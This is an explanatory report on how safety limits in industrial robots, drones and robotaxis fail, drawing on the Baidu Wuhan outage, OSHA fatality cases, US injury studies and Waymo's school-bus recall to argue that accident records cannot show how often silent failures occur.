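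Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His trip, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

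Police suspected an unspecified "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops made a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers more likely than a fault in the driving software. A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were as a minimal risk response. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the recorded message, but it isn't an official finding. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the operator had still not disclosed the cause.

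If the lost connection did stop the cars, stopping may have been a deliberate precaution. Stopping in the lane can be reasonable for one car with a fault, but a hundred cars stopping together block the roads that recovery staff need and create more requests than customer service can answer. Zhu argued that the cars should have been able to pull over without help.

The consequences spread to other companies. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays a report that China stopped issuing new licences, so operators could not add cars or expand to more cities. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. In Wuhan, some users in outlying districts could book rides again in August. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that local officials said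 in November that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

### Defences and what they cost

Separating circuits removes the simplest shared causes of failure. Designers can put two circuits in different boxes, run their cables along different routes and give each its own power supply. This mostly takes extra money and space on a factory floor, but on a drone the second battery and box also add weight and shorten the flight.

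Wiring can also make a hidden failure obvious. The AAIB notes that if Alauda had wired the relay the other way round, a dead kill switch would have cut the power and brought the drone down. The company chose its design so that a faulty kill switch wouldn't crash a working aircraft, which protects the drone but puts people outside the flight area at greater risk.

The AAIB also suggests cutting power automatically when the control signal is lost. A drone that drops at the first interruption would crash often, so a designer might add a short wait. At Goodwood's limits of 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres, the 45-metre buffer allowed a wait of at most 2.1 seconds.

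Diversity helps most when the second protection measures something different, as a cleaning robot's drop sensor does. It also means buying, testing and maintaining two technologies, and it causes more false stops. If either channel can stop the robot and each does so needlessly once a month, the robot stops needlessly about twice a month. A needless stop is mainly a nuisance in a factory but can be dangerous for a drone or a car on a motorway, so designers may use three channels and act when two agree. The third channel adds hardware, and two channels with the same error can outvote the correct one.

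Testing the channels at different times adds little work. If technicians test one channel in January and the other in July, each still gets one test a year, but a fault that disables both is found within six months. In the earlier example with a *β* of 5 percent, this halves the average chance that both channels have failed, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. It works only if a technician who finds one failed channel immediately checks the other. Using a different technician for each channel also makes it less likely that one person's mistake, such as a wrong setting, affects both.

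For vehicle fleets, the equivalent of a separate power supply is the ability to cope without the operator's servers. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. To do this, the car needs enough onboard computing power, sensors and map data to reach a safe place. Operators can also keep more remote staff ready than they normally need, though most of the extra staff would have little to do between blackouts.

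Staged updates prevent a new defect from reaching every vehicle on the same day. An operator installs the software on a few vehicles, waits, and then continues with the rest. This works well for detecting frequent faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 300 kilometres a day, and an update causes a dangerous error once every 500,000 kilometres. The whole fleet would have two or three errors a day, but a one-week trial on 40 cars would have only about a 15 percent chance of producing one.

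A longer trial would catch more defects but also delay repairs. If the update fixes a known danger, such as cars that drive into closed lanes, every car still waiting for it keeps the fault. The operator can restrict those cars until they are updated, for example by keeping them off freeways, but it will lose some trips.

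## What injury, recall and accident records show

Failure-rate calculations predict how often a limit will fail, and records of injuries, recalls and accidents show some of what happens in practice. But agencies and insurers collect these records to count injuries, pay compensation or track repairs, and they rarely require anyone to note whether the robot's limits were working.

### Three counts of robot injuries at work

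Three US studies have used different kinds of records to count robot injuries. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) studied severe injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) studied insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries.

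| Study | Records | What they include | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | National census of workplace deaths, 1992–2017 | Deaths from injuries at work | 41 deaths |
| Sanders and colleagues | Employers' reports to OSHA, 2015–2022 | Hospital stays, amputations and lost eyes | 77 accidents with 93 injuries |
| Suresh and colleagues | Claims to Ohio's state insurer, 2001–2020 | Medical costs and lost pay | 1,076 claims |

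The census of deaths had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each match. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths (83 percent). In 32 of the 41 (78 percent), a robot moving under its own power struck the worker.

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions included the type of work, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, all of which can take people inside the fence.

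Only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, but other robots may have had them too, because the descriptions were short, especially in the early years. Maintenance appears in 42 percent of the descriptions from the first 13 years and 73 percent from the next 13, but the share of descriptions that specify the type of robot rose just as sharply. Layne therefore treats such percentages as lower bounds.

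Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly fractured legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, since a sensor that reliably detects a whole person may miss a hand or a foot. OSHA's severe injury data leave out states that run their own workplace safety programmes, including Michigan, which had six of the deaths in Layne's study, as many as any other state.

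In Ohio, a keyword search produced 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each one and confirmed that 1,076 involved robots. About 85 percent of these were for medical costs alone, with at most seven days off work. Many of the robot claims had little to do with an operating boundary. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from falls and slips. In 19 percent, the robot had no power at the time.

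The reviewers also classed 150 robots as caged and 336 as uncaged, but could not tell for the other 590, or 54.8 percent. The caged share could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 69 percent, depending on how many of the unknown robots had cages. Even knowing which robots were caged would not show whether their gate switches were working.

Suresh and colleagues classified about three-quarters of the claims as involving collaborative robots. Their definition covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, so the figure doesn't mean three-quarters of the injuries came from arms designed to work without a fence.

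### Fewer claims in Ohio

Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61 percent. The researchers suggest that new safety standards and better robots contributed. This is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all the companies.

Injury claims can fall because fewer people work near robots, even if each worker's risk stays the same. If the number of robots grows while claims fall, claims per robot fall faster than the total. Annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so the number of injuries per robot has probably fallen, but the study has no robot count for Ohio. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but 2020 was an unusual year because the pandemic closed many factories for weeks.

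Deaths did not fall in the same way. Layne counted 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, and the rate per robot could have fallen as the number of robots grew. But the Ohio trend consists mostly of minor injuries, so it can't show whether deaths are falling.

The two studies also show that a dataset can easily miss a serious accident. Layne found six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, whereas the Ohio claims from 2001 to 2020 include one. The different periods may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that very large employers tend to insure themselves, so their accidents don't appear in the state insurer's files.

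Industry codes can mislead too. The Ohio study assigned 158 claims to the service sector, but 98 of them came from agency workers in factories.

### Gaps in the fence and closed doors

Individual accident reports contain more detail than the totals, and some have enough to show whether the limit was wrong, failed unnoticed, responded inadequately or was switched off.

A death at a US dairy on 25 June 2020 fits the first description. A worker went to clear a jam or adjust a gate or sensor in a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. He entered through a gap between the frame and a safety gate, according to *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, an OSHA summary copied in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Opening the gate would have stopped the machine, but the gate stayed shut, and a panel returned to its starting position and crushed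 him against the frame.

The limit was wrong because it covered the gate but not the gap beside it. Nothing in the summary suggests that the gate switch was faulty.

A worker at a soft-drink plant had died in much the same way 24 years earlier. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift* describes a computer-operated palletizer that had interlocks on every gate but not on one other opening. On 22 March 1996, the worker entered through that opening to clear a light sensor, and the pallet lift came down on him when the computer tried to reset its cycle. At both plants, someone would have had to walk around the machine and look for other ways in to find the problem, because testing every gate switch would not have revealed it.

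Other accidents happened after a worker entered through the proper door. On 5 February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door behind him, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. A robotic arm struck him and ruptured his intestines. The most likely cause is the design error described earlier, in which the control system treats a closed door as proof of an empty cell. But OSHA's summary leaves out what started the arm, so a faulty switch or stop circuit is also possible.

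SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on a US safety website, describes an accident on 2 December 2024 in which entry sensors stopped a robot when an 18-year-old maintenance worker entered its enclosure to clean a sensor. A colleague who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

### The restart in South Korea

A restart also killed a man in his forties at an Ottogi SF food factory in Goseong, South Korea. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) gives the account that Ottogi, an affiliate of the factory's operator, filed with the stock exchange. Just before noon on 21 September 2026, two workers entered a cell to check a fault in a palletizing robot. One came out, assumed that the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The arm pinned the second man against a pallet, and he died in hospital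 four days later.

Accounts differ on what he was doing. Seoul Shinmun's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026) reports that he had gone under the robot to inspect it. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that the repair was finished, staff had told the workers to leave, and he had stayed to tidy the products on the pallet. In all three accounts, somebody restarted the robot while he was still inside.

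A lock could have prevented this death. Under a lockout procedure, everyone who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the robot until the last person has come out. Labour ministry investigators found that nobody had used locks or warning tags, according to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026), a report by the regional broadcaster KNN. They also found that the dead man, who worked for a contractor, normally drove a forklift and had no maintenance role.

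The reset button apparently worked as designed. If the cell had no sensor to detect people inside, its limit was wrong, because it allowed a restart based on one person's belief that the cell was empty. If it had a sensor that was broken or switched off, the limit failed silently. None of the reports mentions such a sensor, and the police and the ministry were still investigating at the end of September.

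### A broken gate beside an open route

The clearest example of a silent failure is in Michigan State University's *Case 135*, which describes the death of a 46-year-old foreman at a press. A robot took finished parts out of the press, and a system of keys was supposed to keep people away from the robot while it was running. The lock on the gate needed a key from the robot's control panel, and removing that key switched the robot to manual mode.

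The gate's key system had stopped working properly. The key that opened the gate was already in its lock, so someone could walk in while the robot was still in automatic mode. The gate also had no switch of its own to stop the arm, and neither problem affected production.

The foreman entered past the end of the control panel, where there was no barrier, rather than through the gate. He went in to clean the sensors that signal a finished part. When he moved a sensor's connector, the arm started and pushed him into the open press.

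The accident therefore involved two faults. The open route was a wrong limit and probably let him in. The broken key system was a silent failure, but it may have played no part in his death. Investigators examined it only because he died beside it. Their citations covered the lack of interlocked gates, lockout procedures and training, but none named the broken key system, so a researcher who counted causes from them would miss the silent failure.

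### When two accounts of a death disagree

On 7 July 2015, a maintenance technician died on a welding line in Michigan. The line had several robot zones separated by walls that slid up and down, and a robot had jammed while reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. The technician climbed over the wall into that zone to free it. If she had entered through the zone's gate, its robots would have stopped and its walls would have closed it off from the neighbouring zones. Instead, a robot from the zone on the far side came in with a new part and crushed her head.

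Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a limit that may have failed. Software was supposed to keep the robots on either side from being in the middle zone at the same time, but in this account one entered while the other was still there. The summary doesn't explain how this happened. The state's workplace safety agency issued a single serious citation, for not using lockout.

The judge in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021) gives a different account. The technician had apparently first moved the jammed robot out of the way. Sensors in the middle zone then seem to have registered a full fixture as empty, which brought in the next part. A 4-millimetre shift in the part's position was enough to cause that error.

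If the first account is right, the software limit failed or did not apply while one robot was under manual control. If the second is right, that limit had nothing to prevent, and the false reading came from a production sensor not designed to protect people. The short official summary doesn't mention that sensor.

Within hours, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any gate stopped all the zones involved. This would have stopped the far robot as soon as the technician opened the first gate. Before the change, opening a gate stopped only one zone, although a worker freeing a jammed robot could need to enter two.

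### A death that no category fits

In other cases, even the basic type of failure is unknown. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a US robot cell and asked the operator to restart it. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker watched the three robots complete two cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third. The robot came down and killed the worker.

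OSHA's summary fits three explanations. There may have been no sensor at that point, which would make the limit wrong. A sensor may have failed to react, or somebody may have switched the protection off for the test.

Researchers can also miss such cases altogether. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list each accident's date, industry and short title, and whether anyone died, but not the state of the safeguards. In a version from May 2025, the 20 newest entries go back to January 2019. They include a death from natural causes and an electrical burn, but neither the 2019 laser accident nor the dairy death, though both happened in that period.

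### What US rules require people to report

Reports in the main US systems start with harm, damage or a known defect, so a limit that fails without any of these usually leaves no public record.

| System | What triggers a report | What it does not collect |
|---|---|---|
| Severe workplace injuries (OSHA) | A death, amputation, lost eye or hospital stay | Near misses, hours worked near robots and the state of each safeguard |
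| Automated vehicle crashes (NHTSA) | A crash that injures someone or damages property | Breaches without a crash, miles driven and the state of each limit |
| Vehicle recalls (NHTSA) | A decision that a safety defect exists | Miles driven and how often vehicles met the hazard |
| Small commercial drones (Federal Aviation Administration) | A serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other property | Harmless geofence breaches, flight hours and geofence settings |

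NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order covers crashes in which the automated system was running at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, and companies must report the serious ones within days. The form has a field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the closest any of these reporting systems comes to collecting data on an operating limit. But the company may claim confidentiality for that entry, the software version and its description of the crash.

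Even if the answer were public, it would not show whether a monitor had failed. A car can be inside its ODD with a broken rain sensor, or leave it with every monitor working because the response comes too late. The order also doesn't require a report when a car drives between cones into a closed lane and out again without touching anything, because that isn't a crash.

Recall filings cover some of these events, because a defect can justify a recall before anyone is hurt. A company must file within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, and describe the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. Before that, the company or the regulator has to recognise a pattern. The form also has a space for the cause, which Waymo left blank in its flood and construction-zone filings.

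Drone pilots in the United States normally have ten days to report an accident that meets the reporting threshold. A drone that leaves its geofence and lands in an empty field does not meet it. Britain's accident investigators have published reports on several fly-aways that hurt nobody, including those at Durham and Goodwood, and these describe the geofence or kill switch in far more detail than a US form would. But nobody publishes a count of the flights on which the geofence worked, or on which it was broken and the drone stayed inside it by chance.

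### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of what these systems miss. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, a rule that limits when a car may move. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and was waiting for it sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way. The feature then overrode the rule to wait, and the car moved off to clear the road.

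The older feature had not caused this problem before, so testing it alone might not have revealed the fault. Waymo installed the release across much of its fleet in mid-September. The first event it later linked to the defect happened on 22 September, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. The fault was therefore active for about two to six weeks before Waymo understood it.

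NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and along its left side, near children getting off. The car hit no one, so the crash-reporting order did not apply, and NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency had only that one report on file, but it judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

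Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which had the defect, and required no further work on the cars. It put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where regulators could check whether the remedy had worked.

### How to tell whether the repair worked

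The recall report lists 12 citations linked to the defect, for events between 25 September and 14 November. The last event happened while Waymo was still installing the update. The report doesn't give that car's software version, so it's unclear whether the car had been repaired.

Twelve citations in about 37 weekdays is roughly one every three school days. There were 11 weekdays between the end of the installation and the recall decision, five of them in Thanksgiving week, when many schools close. If the update had no effect, about two more citations would be expected in the other six days, with about a 14 percent chance of none. Waymo's driving logs would allow a stronger test because they also include events that no police officer or bus camera recorded.

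Twelve illegal passes without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one pass in ten ended in a collision, 12 in a row would all end safely about 28 percent of the time. The true risk may be far lower than one in ten, since Waymo points out that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working throughout.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query, to investigate whether a completed recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) likewise describes the query as asking whether the 2025 recall was effective.

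That pattern shows that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. If the update prevented 80 percent of the illegal passes, a fleet of the same size would still collect about 12 citations over a 180-day school year, as many as it had collected in under two months before the update. With more cars or more miles, most of the known incidents would soon date from after the update, even though it had removed most of the risk.

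To separate these possibilities, regulators need to know how many times the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update, and how many times they drove on. They also need the cause of each later event, because a car that fails to detect a bus's stop arm has a different fault from one that detects it but prioritizes clearing the road. The 2025 update mainly targeted the second problem, although Waymo said it included other improvements around school buses.

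Waymo evidently has some of these numbers, but the recall report doesn't include them. Its engineers found the defect while analysing how often its cars passed stopped buses, and its Safety Board compared information about the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

### Comparing injury crashes with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can divide its crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers did this for 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent.

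Employees of the company whose cars were assessed wrote the study, though the crash data came from mandatory reports to NHTSA. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so any such study needs a carefully chosen benchmark. The reduction at junctions is large enough that modest errors in the benchmark would not reverse it.

The result still can't show whether a particular limit works, because a fleet can have an excellent injury record while one of its limits is failing in every car. The mileage ends in January 2025, before the school-bus defect existed and before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. More recent mileage might not reveal such defects either. The school-bus defect caused at least 12 illegal passes but no collisions, so it added nothing to the number of injury crashes.

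A car could also obey every limit and still crash often because it brakes too late in ordinary traffic. Passengers can use the crash rate to judge whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver, but parents at a bus stop need to know how often the car stays stopped while the bus's stop arm is out.

### Why there is no rate of silent failure

These records show that limits do fail silently. The Michigan key system was already broken when the foreman died, and Waymo's whole affected fleet had the school-bus defect before its engineers found it. People have also died where limits worked as designed, at gaps in a fence or after a colleague pressed reset. But agencies recorded these cases because somebody was hurt or a regulator became involved, so the mix of causes among them is weak evidence of the mix across all robots.

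Accident records can't show how often limits fail, because they contain neither a complete count of failures nor a measure of exposure, such as operating hours or the number of times someone relied on the limit. A failed limit can appear in them only if someone needed it and harm followed, and even then the description may omit the failure.

Injury counts can't fill the gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose people across a country's robot cells open a gate 10,000 times a year and rely on it to stop a moving arm. The table shows two very different sets of gates.

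| | Mostly reliable gates | Often ineffective gates |
|---|---|---|
| Entries a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the gate fails to stop the arm | 0.44% | 10% |
| Entries without protection | 44 | 1,000 |
| Chance of injury on each of those entries | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Injuries a year | About 4 | 5 |

The gates in the second column fail more than 20 times as often, but the injury counts are almost the same because workers there are better at keeping clear of the arm. The injury count alone could not show which column described the country.

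Better accident forms would help with part of this. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed descriptions, and Layne reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a separate code for robots, which would make keyword searches unnecessary. Forms could also record which limits should have prevented the accident, whether each was working and when somebody last tested it. That would show how often failed limits contribute to injuries, but it would not count the failed limits that haven't hurt anyone yet.

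Factories could supply the missing count by pooling the results of their periodic proof tests, including the passes. Researchers could then divide the number of failed gates, scanners and stop circuits by the number of tests or years in service. Fleet operators could do the same with their logs by counting every encounter with a stopped school bus, a closed lane or deep water. The Michigan key system would have counted as a failure in such a record even if the robot had never hurt anyone.
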